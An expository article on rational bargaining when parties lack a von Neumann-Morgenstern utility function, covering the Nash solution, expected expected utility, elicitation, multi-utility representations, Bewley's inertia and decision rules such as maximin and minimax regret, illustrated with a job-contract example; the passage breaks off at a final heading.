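# Rational bargaining without a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function

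## What a bargainer is assumed to know about its own preferences

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, covers situations in which parties could all gain by cooperating but disagree about how. Examples include an employer and a trade union negotiating wages, or two governments negotiating a trade treaty. In their introduction to *Bargaining and markets*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1990) trace the formal theory to the mathematician John Nash's work in the early 1950s.

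The standard theory assumes that each party has a von Neumann-Morgenstern (vNM) utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the party ranks lotteries by their expected utility. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a known probability for each. Many people who negotiate cannot supply such a function. They may not know what they want, or they may be unable to compare two offers. There are several rival answers to whether they can still bargain rationally, and by what rule.

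### The bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two individuals who can collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way, where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an analyst can put a real negotiation into this form by listing every feasible deal, working out what follows if the talks fail, and finding each party's payoff from each of these outcomes. The result is a set of points in a plane, with one party's payoff on each axis. One of these points is the disagreement point, which gives the parties' payoffs unless both agree to a deal.

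Kıbrıs's running example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the tariff the candidate will charge on imports from the Union during accession. If the talks fail, the old tariff stays and the country does not join. Suppose both sides prefer accession at any tariff to failure, the candidate wants the tariff high, and the Union wants it low.

Suppose also that an adviser knows only these rankings. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, list what can still be required of a solution: it must be feasible, it must be no worse for either party than disagreement, and no other deal may be better for one party without being worse for the other. They call this a modest conclusion, and in the tariff case every tariff meets all three requirements. Nash narrowed the choice by also using information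 about which risks each party would take to get the deals it likes.

### From preferences to numbers

Risk enters through the vNM theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four axioms behind it, all of them conditions on how a person ranks lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as preferred as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as preferred as A, and C as B, then C is at least as preferred as A.
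- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

A person has a vNM utility function if and only if their preferences satisfy all four axioms. Like a temperature scale, the function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

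Utility numbers come from comparisons between sure things and gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the traveller finds a sure trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok's utility would be 4, which carries the same information. These numbers can't be used to compare two people, because two travellers might give identical answers even if one would be delighted to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option.

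The procedure assumes that the traveller can name the probability at which she is indifferent for every outcome that might come up, and that her answers are consistent with one another. Nash described his assumptions as idealisations, including the assumptions that each party "can accurately compare his desires for various things" and fully knows the other's tastes. The first assumption in his list is completeness, which means that a person facing two prospects can decide which is preferable or that they are equally desirable.

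Nash's list also contains a version of independence. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues write in *Nash was a first to axiomatize expected utility* (2016) that Nash and the economist Jacob Marschak were the first to state this condition, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had needed but left out. In 1950 Nash gave no argument for modelling bargainers this way, as Bastianello and LiCalzi point out, but in 1953 he gave one based on attitudes to risk.

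### Why the Nash solution needs those numbers

The Nash solution is the deal that maximises the product of the parties' utility gains over the disagreement point. If v and w are the two parties' utility functions and d is disagreement, it is the deal a for which

(v(a) − v(d)) × (w(a) − w(d))

is largest. Nash derived the product from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet. Kıbrıs states them as four axioms:

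- Pareto optimality: no other feasible deal is better for one party without being worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable in utility terms, they gain equally.
- Scale invariance: a new zero or unit for either party's utility does not change the deal.
- Contraction independence: if some deals drop out but the chosen one remains available, the parties keep it.

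The proof starts by rescaling both utilities, which scale invariance allows, so that disagreement is at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product of utilities is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery between it and (1, 1) that gave it a small enough probability would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric region bounded by the line where the utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality make (1, 1) the solution for the larger region, and contraction independence makes it the solution for the original set too.

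The argument relies on the vNM axioms in two places. Scale invariance is a natural condition only if the zero and unit are the only arbitrary features of the utility numbers. The lottery step works only if each party values a lottery at its expected utility. Kıbrıs illustrates the second with a couple who cannot agree on whether to go to the park or the cinema. In the theory, a coin toss between the two is another possible agreement, and its utility to each person is the average of their utilities for the two outings.

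The tariff negotiation shows why the Nash solution needs more than each side's ranking of sure tariffs. Let t be the tariff, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let disagreement be worth 0 to both sides. If the candidate's utility is t and the Union's is 1 − t, the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two, is t = 1/2. If the candidate's utility is √t instead, it ranks sure tariffs exactly as before, but the Nash solution drops to t = 1/3 because the candidate is now more risk-averse. It previously needed a sure tariff of at least 1/2 to give up a coin flip between 0 and 1, and now it would accept 1/4. Kıbrıs notes that, in general, a party does better under the Nash solution as its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Doubling the Union's utility in the original example leaves the tariff at 1/2, because this only changes the unit.

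In this example, raising one side's utility to a power between 0 and 1 moves the Nash solution towards the tariff that the other side wants. By choosing the side and the power, one can place the solution at any tariff strictly between 0 and 1 without changing how either side ranks sure tariffs. The Nash solution therefore does not determine a deal for a bargainer who can rank deals but not lotteries over deals.

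Nash's own example involves two men, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods without money. Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. On the utilities that Nash stipulated, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The two gains can't be compared, because each man's unit of utility is arbitrary. Money can make bargaining easier. Nash showed that if the parties can pay each other and utility is roughly linear in the amounts at stake, they end up with equal money profits. Much commercial haggling may be close enough to this that nobody needs to think about lotteries. The assumption of a known utility function becomes demanding when a deal bundles money with things that are hard to price, such as time, risk or where to live.

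Bastianello and LiCalzi object that, even where bargainers have vNM utility functions, Nash's model discards everything about them except their attitudes to risk. If two risk-neutral people divide a prize worth 1 euro to one of them and 1,000 euros to the other, Nash's solution prescribes the same division as if the prize were worth 1 euro to both. They also repeat a complaint from Rubinstein, Thomson and Safra (1992), in *On the Interpretation of the Nash Bargaining Solution*, that a product of two vNM utilities has no clear meaning.

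### Four ways to lack a usable utility function

A bargainer can fall short of Nash's idealisation for different reasons. They may all look like hesitation to the other bargainer, but they need different remedies.

In the mildest case, the bargainer has a utility function but does not know it, or would need too long to state it. For example, someone buying a first house may have definite preferences between a garden and a short commute but discover them only after a dozen viewings. As with other unknown facts, one can find out more by asking questions, which researchers call preference elicitation, or act on a best estimate.

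A bargainer may instead have gaps in its preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the question of whether anyone must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people living to sixty. A small improvement to one option can distinguish a preferential gap from indifference. A musician who is indifferent between two orchestras will prefer one of them if it offers an extra 100 euros a year, but a musician with a preferential gap between them may still prefer neither.

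Whether gaps in a person's preferences are a defect depends partly on what a preference is. For economists who equate preference with choice, preferences are automatically complete, because a person always ends up choosing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and on that view a person may not have made the judgement. Many of them therefore deny that rationality requires completeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists still impose a weaker requirement, that it must be possible to fill the gaps without violating the other requirements of rationality.

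More questions will not help someone whose preferences have a true gap, and they may do harm if an adviser records her arbitrary answers as measurements. She needs a theory that leaves the gaps in place and a rule for choosing between options she does not rank. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed such a theory, parallel to the vNM one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later showed that preferences that satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a set of vNM utility functions instead of a single one. A separate worry is that gaps expose her to a money pump, a series of trades, known in advance, that leaves her with something worse than she could have kept.

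Some bargainers know exactly how they rank every option, but their rankings violate independence. In the encyclopedia's version of the classic example, from the economist Maurice Allais, an organiser draws one of 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 tickets that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The second pair of options is the first pair with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so independence implies that the preference should not change. No utility function fits both choices because, if u($0) = 0, the first requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller.

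People who choose this way often do so because the risk of ending up with nothing matters more to them when they could have had a sure $2,400. Their preferences have no gaps, but they have no von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function to elicit. The Nash product is a problem for them because its factors are expected utilities, and the remedy is to define the solution without them. Rubinstein and colleagues did this with their ordinal-Nash solution, which is defined directly from preferences over gambles between a deal and breakdown.

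Finally, a bargainer may have several conflicting sets of preferences, each complete. A doctor considering offers of a post abroad may rank them one way as a researcher and the opposite way as a parent, without being mistaken in either ranking about what she wants. A firm whose sales and legal departments must both approve a contract is in a similar position. The obvious remedy is to settle the conflict fairly, perhaps by treating the competing preferences as parties to a bargain of their own. This case closely resembles a preferential gap, since a set of utility functions can represent either. The two differ in whether a good choice ought to strike a fair balance among the functions in the set.

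### Ana's contract

We can compare the remedies using a small example. Ana is negotiating a job contract. Her utility function is u1 if she cares mostly about pay and u2 if she cares mostly about free time, but she cannot tell which is the case. The talks may end in agreement on one of three packages, or they may fail.

| Outcome | u1 (mostly pay) | u2 (mostly free time) |
|---|---|---|
| Package X | 1 | 0.1 |
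| Package Y | 0.1 | 1 |
| Package Z | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |

Package X is a well-paid job with long hours, Y is a poorly paid job with short hours, and Z lies in between. Each column is a vNM utility function with no deal at 0 and the best package at 1, so the entries have the same meaning as the traveller's 3/4 for Bangkok. Under u1, Z is as good as a coin flip between X and no deal, and Y is as good as a one-in-ten chance of X and otherwise no deal. Under u2, the values of X and Y are swapped. Every package is better than no deal under both functions.

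The common scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, so a step of 0.1 in one column need not matter as much to Ana as a step of 0.1 in the other. The two travellers' answers did not make their holidays comparable for the same reason. Any rule that adds or averages across the columns needs a further assumption about how steps in the two columns compare.

The table fits more than one account of Ana's trouble. One column may be her true utility function, though she does not yet know which. She may instead have a preference only where the two columns agree. Or both columns may describe her preferences, and she is as divided as the doctor. If her preferences are complete but violate independence, neither column describes her, and an adviser would have to ask how she ranks gambles over the packages as well as the packages themselves.

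## The view that unknown preferences still call for expected utility

If one column of Ana's table is her true utility function, then she is ignorant of a fact about herself, and the standard theory already covers ignorance of facts. A job candidate who does not know whether the employer will survive the next two years puts a probability on it and averages over the possibilities. Ana can likewise put a probability on each utility function she might have, work out each package's expected utility under each function, and average the results. Boutilier (2003), in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, calls this average expected expected utility, and points out that the theory of games with incomplete information, in which players are unsure of one another's utility functions, rests on the same idea.

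### Averaging over Ana's two functions

If p is the probability that u1 is Ana's function, the expected expected utility of a package a is

p × u1(a) + (1 − p) × u2(a).

X scores 0.1 + 0.9p, Y scores 1 − 0.9p, and Z scores 0.5 at any odds. At even odds X and Y each score 0.55, and at any other odds one of them scores higher than that, so Z is never the best option.

That may seem wrong, because Z is the only package that would suit Ana tolerably well either way. The orthodox reply is that she is treating uncertainty about her own tastes differently from other risks. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, argues that anyone who accepts the traditional axioms should average over the utility functions they might have. Each outcome can be described so that it includes Ana's tastes. "X, for someone who cares mostly about pay" and "X, for someone who cares mostly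 about free time" are then two different outcomes, and accepting X is a lottery over them. If her preferences among such lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms, she must rank the packages by expected utility. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to explain why uncertainty about oneself should count differently from uncertainty about the employer.

Averaging also lets standard bargaining theory apply to Ana, since a weighted average of vNM utility functions is itself a vNM utility function. Suppose the employer gains 0.5 from X or Y and 0.6 from Z. At even odds, the Nash products are 0.275 for both X and Y and 0.3 for Z, so the Nash solution is Z. Ana can therefore end up with the compromise package, but only because the employer prefers it to X and Y.

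### The value of finding out

In a single choice, as Houlding notes, Ana acts exactly like someone who knows that the average is her utility function. Unlike that person, she can gain from learning her preferences before she chooses. If she learned which function was hers, she would take X under u1 and Y under u2, and score 1 either way. Her expected score would rise from 0.55 to 1, so the discovery is worth up to 0.45.

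Weaker evidence is worth less. A friend whose guesses about Ana are right 80% of the time would raise her expected score to 0.82, a gain of 0.27. If Ana were already 90% sure of u1, the friend's guess would be worth nothing, because she would choose X whatever the friend guessed.

In Houlding's example, a woman buying fruit for lunch has often eaten apples but has never tried a banana. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 to her, and a banana is equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.9. For one lunch she should buy the apple, since the banana's expected value is only 0.45. Over ten lunches she should start with the banana and then stick to whichever fruit she prefers, which gives her an expected total of 6.75 instead of the 5 she would get from buying only apples. A trial period in a job contract can be worth having for the same reason, even if the job looks slightly worse at first.

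Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. Houlding describes Erdem and Keane's study of laundry detergent purchases by 3,000 American households. A model in which shoppers try unfamiliar brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always buy what currently seems best.

An adviser can use the same reasoning to decide which questions to ask. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked this out for pregnant women deciding whether to have a prenatal test. The more accurate of the two available tests carried a higher risk of miscarriage, and the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about the possible outcomes. The adviser starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from women who faced the decision earlier, and then repeats a cycle:

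1. Find the strategy that is best on average over the utility functions the woman might have.
2. Estimate the expected loss, meaning how far this strategy falls short, on average, of the one that would be best if her function were known.
3. Stop if the loss is below a chosen threshold.
4. Otherwise, ask the question whose answer would most improve the expected quality of the decision, and update the probabilities.

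Ana's expected loss at even odds is 0.45, the same as the value of learning everything.

Each question compares a sure outcome with a gamble, as in the traveller's case. An adviser using the traditional method finds the exact point of indifference for one outcome before starting on the next. Chajewska and colleagues instead move between outcomes. They prove that the most valuable question always sets the odds at a point where two strategies tie, since an answer matters only if it could change the recommendation.

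They tested the procedure on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 women, in a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser of two thresholds, it took between 2.3 and 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the average loss to at most 0.015. The largest single loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the stricter one. These figures measure how quickly the procedure gets close to the recorded functions, not how well those functions captured what the women wanted.

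The method considers only one question ahead, because evaluating every possible series of questions is intractable. Even so, the results suggest that someone who could never write down her whole utility function may need to settle only a small part of it. One reason, given in Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, is that the utilities of outcomes that cannot arise in a given situation do not affect the decision.

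### Keeping options open

A bargainer who cannot learn her preferences before signing may be able to negotiate a contract that lets her choose later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices among menus, from which a person will later pick one item. For someone who knows her tastes, a menu is worth as much as its best item. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) gives the example of a diner who is unsure whether she will want salad or steak tonight, and so may strictly prefer a menu with both to one with either alone. Kreps identified the conditions under which such a person's choices look as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu is then the average, over her possible tastes, of the value of the best item under each.

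Suppose Ana will know her tastes after six months, and we ignore what happens before then. A contract that fixes X now is worth 0.55 to her. A contract that lets her choose between X and Y after six months is worth 1, and one that lets her choose between X and Z is worth 0.75. Z is never her best choice on its own, but having it as an alternative to X adds 0.2. If Ana asks for a clause that lets her choose later, an employer might think she is not serious about the job, when she is only acting on her uncertainty.

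However, wanting flexibility does not prove that someone is averaging. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that whenever a person finds every menu at least as good as any part of it, her choices also fit a model of extreme pessimism about her future tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to menus of lotteries. This made it possible to identify which future preferences a person considers possible, but not how likely she thinks each one is, because of a difficulty that affects the whole approach.

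### The scale problem

Multiply every entry in u2 by 3. This changes only the unit, so every preference within u2 stays as it was. But at even odds X now scores 0.65, Y scores 1.55 and Z scores 1, so Y wins outright where it used to tie with X. Boutilier warns that expected expected utility is sensitive in this way to how one represents each function. (Only the unit causes trouble. Moving the zero of u2 adds the same amount to every package.)

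*Contingent preference for flexibility* (Sadowski, 2013) explains why choices among menus cannot reveal the probabilities a person assigns to her possible utility functions. Multiplying a utility function by some number has the same effect on choice as raising its probability relative to the others by the same factor. Tripling u2 at even odds is equivalent to leaving u2 unchanged and giving it a probability of 3/4. If Ana picks Y, an observer cannot tell whether she thinks she probably cares about free time or thinks more would be at stake if she did.

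This equivalence also limits how much the choice of scale matters. Z is not the best option at any odds, so it is not the best on any scale either. But the choice between X and Y does depend on the scale, and so does the value to Ana of learning her tastes. Shrinking u2 to a third of its original size lowers that value from 0.45 to 0.15.

The Nash solution's scale invariance does not help. The solution stays the same if Ana multiplies her averaged function by 3, but it can change if she multiplies only one of the two functions she averages. With the employer's gains as before, tripling u2 moves the solution from Z to Y.

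Averaging therefore needs what Houlding calls commensurable utilities. Ana would have to compare getting Y as someone who loves free time with a gamble that might give her X as someone who loves money. Nobody can offer her that gamble, because nobody can choose her tastes for her. It is more natural to ask whether it would be worse to take the long hours and find that she wanted the time, or to take the low pay and find that she wanted the money. The original table treats the two mistakes as equally bad, with a loss of 0.9 each. If Ana has a view on this, it gives her the scale she needs, and if not, she can use one of several conventions.

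One way to make the possible utility functions comparable is to give reference outcomes the same values under every function. Chajewska and colleagues do this with the best and worst outcomes in the decision. A typical medical question offers a pill that will either cure the patient or cause a painless death. If everyone agrees on which outcomes are best and worst, a score of 0.7 under any function means that an outcome is as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, so the average has a clear meaning. This still assumes that the difference between worst and best matters equally under each function, which is plausible when the difference is between death and health.

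Ana has no such obvious yardstick. The no-deal outcome can serve as the zero in both columns, but she needs a second reference outcome. Suppose that €10,000 in cash with no job is worth 0.2 under u1 and 0.1 under u2, and that two months' paid leave with no job is worth 0.1 under u1 and 0.2 under u2. If the cash must have the same value in both columns, u2 doubles relative to u1 and Y wins. If the leave must have the same value, u1 doubles relative to u2 and X wins. Each yardstick assumes that the reference outcome matters equally to Ana whichever function describes her tastes, but the two functions differ in how much weight they give to money and time.

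A second convention scales every function so that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes this as the usual way to make functions comparable, and the relative utilitarian solution applies a similar scaling to the two parties in a bargain. The convention assumes that as much is at stake for Ana under one function as under the other. It also lets irrelevant offers affect the choice. Suppose the employer proposes a night-shift package worth 0 under u1 and −1 under u2. Ana would never accept it, but u2 now runs from −1 to 1, so rescaling halves every difference in u2, and X beats Y. An employer who wanted her to take X could propose the night shifts for that reason alone. Fixing the range over all outcomes in advance would prevent this, but the scale would then depend on extreme outcomes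 that have little to do with the job.

Giving each function the same variance over the list of outcomes makes the scale depend less on the two extremes. Ana's columns contain the same four numbers in a different order, so their variances are equal and X and Y still tie. But the result depends on how one counts outcomes. If the employer lists X twice, once for each of two offices between which Ana is indifferent, the variance of u1 exceeds that of u2. Equalising the variances then enlarges u2 by about 15% relative to u1, and Y wins. Sadowski uses a scaling of this kind, in which a taste's utilities sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1, but only to label tastes. His model has a separate number for each taste's intensity. Using equal variance as a repair assumes that all these intensities are equal.

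Choices can sometimes reveal the scale if more can be observed. In Sadowski's example, a retailer signs a contract with a supplier before she knows whether demand will be high or low. Only she will observe demand, but the contract can depend on a public index of consumer confidence. Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely. Suppose also that an improvement that helps only when demand is high is worth three times as much to her if it applies when confidence is high as when it is low, and that an improvement that helps only when demand is low is worth half as much when confidence is high as when it is low. The unit of utility cancels out of both ratios, which together imply that the probability of high demand is 0.6 when confidence is high and 0.2 when it is low. Once these probabilities are known, her other choices fix the relative scale of her utilities.

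The method assumes that confidence affects how likely each level of demand is, not how much profit matters to her. Sadowski shows that her choices among contracts could not refute this assumption. Ahn and Sarver instead combine choices among menus with the frequency of later choices from those menus. If a diner orders steak on 70% of her visits, that frequency indicates how likely she is to want steak, and her choice of restaurants indicates how much she cares about being able to order it. Neither method offers much to someone like Ana, who is signing one contract and does not yet know how she would make the choices they require.

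### When there may be no preference to discover

So far we have assumed that one of the columns is Ana's true utility function. This reasonably describes the house buyer who learns what she likes by viewing houses. She can judge her probabilities well or badly, and her later reactions are evidence about them. Probabilities also have a clear meaning in the prenatal study, where they are frequencies among women who faced the same decision.

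In other cases, the questioning may partly create the answer. Chajewska and colleagues note that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that the values people settle on depend on the sequence of odds they are offered. Measurement error could explain some of this. But if Ana's answers keep changing with the method, an adviser has less reason to think they measure a fixed quantity.

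Someone with no settled preference today may still have one in two years, and she can put probabilities on that. But the job she takes may influence that preference. Houlding distinguishes learning what one likes from coming to like something else, and thinks fashions are mostly the latter. If long hours would make Ana care mostly about pay, and short hours would make her care mostly about free time, then X and Y would each score 1 and she would have nothing useful to find out beforehand. A single probability for u1 cannot describe this case, because the probability depends on which package she takes.

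A defender of expected utility can also stop assuming that there is a fact to discover. *On expected utility, part 2*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that there is often no "true utility" and argues that a person must then decide how much things matter. Its example is a gardener who can go for a walk or stay at home to protect the garden from deer that might come. If saving the garden is worth ten walks, going out amounts to treating the chance of deer as below 10%, even if the gardener refuses to estimate it. Likewise, if Ana signs for X, she acts as if u1 had at least as much weight as u2, where weight combines probability and scale.

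On this view the scale problem is less troubling, since the combined weight is Ana's to choose. But the 0.45 no longer measures anything she could gain by investigating, because a trial month or a good adviser cannot reveal a weight she has not yet chosen. The argument also depends on her wanting all her choices to fit a single utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences. If pay and free time are incommensurable for Ana, choosing X shows only that she had to choose something, and she need not give the two functions the same weights next time.

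## Holding a set of utility functions instead of one

Suppose Ana declines to weigh her two columns against each other and has a preference only where they agree. She then prefers any package to no deal but has a preferential gap between any two packages. On this view, her gaps are not irrational.

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, notes that Aumann criticised completeness both as an inaccurate description of people and as an unsound standard for them. Aumann proved that a person with incomplete preferences can still have a utility function that respects every preference she does hold. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, explain that such a function gives a higher number to whichever option she prefers and equal numbers to options between which she is indifferent. The average of Ana's columns at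 even odds is one such function, but it also puts X (0.55) above Z (0.5), a preference she does not have. Someone who saw only the average could not tell which of its rankings reflected her preferences.

In 1964 Aumann corrected one of his theorems, which was false as first stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the person's preferences, as in Ana's case, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

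### Preferring only what no function ranks lower

A set of utility functions can represent Ana's preferences without adding any she doesn't have. In the expected multi-utility model, a person prefers one lottery to another only if every utility function in a set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. A theorem that Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok published in 2004 identifies the preferences that fit this model. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, proves a version for lotteries with finitely many prizes, drawn from a finite or countably infinite list of outcomes. This version drops the vNM axiom of completeness, keeps transitivity and independence, and requires every lottery to be at least as good as itself. It also states continuity differently, requiring that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good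 as its counterpart in another, the same is true of their limits.

Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for any lotteries p and q,

p is at least as good as q ⇔ E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. If the functions in U disagree about p and q, the person has a gap between them. If Ana's package X improves slightly, so that it scores 1.01 and 0.11, she still has no preference between it and Y.

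The proof is geometric. Independence implies that whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the change in probabilities from q to p. If two such changes each leave the person no worse off, so does any positive combination of them, and therefore the acceptable changes form a convex cone. A closed convex cone is the set of points that satisfy a collection of linear conditions, and here each condition is that the change does not lower expected utility under one utility function.

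The set U is essentially unique. One can rescale its functions, move their zeros, or add weighted averages of them without changing any preference. Tripling u2 therefore doesn't change Ana's preferences, though it made Y beat X when she averaged. Because she never compares a step in one column with a step in the other, she avoids the scale problem but ranks fewer options.

Leonetti's version can fail when there are uncountably many outcomes, such as all the possible wages between two limits. Dubra and colleagues' theorem covers that case with a different continuity condition.

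### Staying put until a gain is clear

Bewley's paper, which first circulated in 1986, adds a rule for acting on incomplete preferences. In his model, the incompleteness comes from beliefs. A person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one gamble to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution. Nau points out in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (2006) that a set of utility functions with a single probability distribution leads to the same mathematics, with the roles of utility and probability reversed.

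Someone who puts the chance of a recession somewhere between 30% and 50% would buy a ticket that pays €1 in a recession for less than 30 cents, and would sell one for more than 50 cents. At prices in between she has no preference, and Bewley assumes that she does nothing, because under his inertia assumption a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. He uses this assumption to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. Two such people would bet on an event only if one person's lowest probability for it exceeds the other's highest.

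Inertia can make a negotiator demand payment to switch between two packages in either direction. Suppose Ana already works on the terms of package X, and her employer wants to switch her to Z. The switch lowers her score by 0.5 under u1, so she refuses it without compensation. In the earlier example, €10,000 was worth 0.2 under u1 and 0.1 under u2. If cash adds the same amount to the score of any package, she needs €25,000 to accept the switch. If she had started on Z, a switch to X would have lowered her score by 0.4 under u2, and she would have needed €40,000.

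Economists call a similar pattern the endowment effect: people want more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. *Caution and Reference Effects*, by Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, derives this effect by assuming that people are unsure how to trade goods off against each other and respond cautiously. The model produces the effect even when people treat gains and losses symmetrically.

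In Ana's job negotiations, the status quo is no deal, and every package beats that, so inertia won't stop her from signing. But it can make the package she ends up with depend on the order of the offers. In Bewley's version for surprise offers, whatever a person accepts becomes her new status quo. If Ana provisionally accepts Z, she will then turn down X and Y, just as she would have stuck with X if it had come first. An employer who understands this will open with the package it likes best.

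Bewley does not claim that rationality requires any of this. In his view, a rational person does the best she can to further her own interests and values, and when these don't settle a choice, either option is rational. Inertia is an extra assumption, consistent with rationality. He argues that it keeps people from constantly changing their plans and protects them from money pumps.

Staying with an earlier plan can still leave a person worse off if she could have foreseen the new offer. In Bewley's example, someone borrows against a future income of either 3 or 5, and puts the probability of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. If she ignores the small chance that an insurer will approach her before the income arrives, she may borrow 2 and later find no clear gain in buying insurance. However small that chance, she would have done better under every probability in her range by borrowing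 slightly more and planning to insure if she could. A negotiator with gaps in her preferences therefore has reason to plan for likely counter-offers before she settles on a position.

Bewley suspects that vague preferences and beliefs also explain some features of wage bargaining. Even if a firm's owners and workers share all their information and agree on what counts as a fair division, they can honestly disagree about which wage is fair when the firm's prospects are hard to assess. No outsider can say who is right, so either side can exaggerate. Bewley suggests that the cost of strikes and lockouts may keep this exaggeration in check, and that bargaining is more costly when the situation is vaguer. The parties can save some of this cost with simple, long-term contracts, or with a formula that adjusts the last wage for productivity and the cost of living. He presents these ideas as speculation,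 and his paper contains no data on wages.

### Rules for choosing among packages with gaps between them

Inertia gives no guidance when several options beat the status quo. Four other rules do, at least to some extent:

- Maximality: Ana may choose any package unless she prefers another available one to it.
- E-admissibility: she may choose a package only if it is best under some function in her set or some weighted average of them.
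- Maximin: she chooses the package whose lowest score is highest.
- Minimax regret: she chooses the package whose largest shortfall from the best available score is smallest.

The table gives the figures these rules need. Regret is the shortfall from the best score in each column, which is 1 in both.

| Option | u1 | u2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package X | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
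| Package Y | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Package Z | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Coin flip between X and Y | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Setting aside the coin flip, maximality lets Ana choose X, Y or Z, since she prefers none of them to any other. The rule excludes only a failed negotiation, which she could have ruled out without it. Bewley accepts that people may be indecisive in this way. Two negotiators with identical preferences may choose differently, and an observer who knew those preferences exactly could not predict their choices.

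E-admissibility narrows the choice to X and Y, because Z is not best at any weights. But the rule would let Ana take Z if the employer offered only X and Z, or only Y and Z. Z is best against X if u1 has a weight of at most 4/9, which means leaning towards free time, and best against Y if u1 has a weight of at least 5/9, which means leaning towards pay. No single weighting meets both conditions, which is a good reason to exclude Z when all three are available, even though this looks inconsistent.

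Maximin and minimax regret both recommend Z, the package that many people would think of first, but they bring back the scale problem. If we triple u2, the largest regrets become 2.7 for X, 0.9 for Y and 1.5 for Z, and minimax regret switches to Y. Maximin still recommends Z after that change, but it depends on each function's zero point as well as its unit. Adding 1 to every entry in u2 changes no preference within the column, yet it raises the lowest score of X to 1, so maximin switches to X.

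Maximin also breaks independence. Ana prefers Z to X because Z's lowest score is 0.5 and X's is 0.1. A half-and-half mixture of Z and Y scores 0.3 and 0.75, while a half-and-half mixture of X and Y scores 0.55 under both functions. She therefore prefers the mixture that contains X, even though she prefers Z to X.

Under minimax regret, the choice between two offers can depend on whether a third is available. If the employer withdraws X, the best remaining score under u1 falls to 0.5. The largest regret is then 0.4 for Y and 0.5 for Z, so Ana switches from Z to Y, even though she would have refused X. An employer who wanted her to take Z could keep offering X just to prevent this switch.

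All four rules reject Z if the parties can agree to toss a coin. An even coin flip between X and Y beats Z under both functions, so Ana prefers the flip to Z if she has expected multi-utility preferences. Maximality then excludes Z and, like E-admissibility, permits X, Y or any lottery between them. Maximin and minimax regret both recommend the even flip, although philosophers and economists dispute whether a sensible person would prefer a coin flip to every sure deal.

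### Completing a partial ranking

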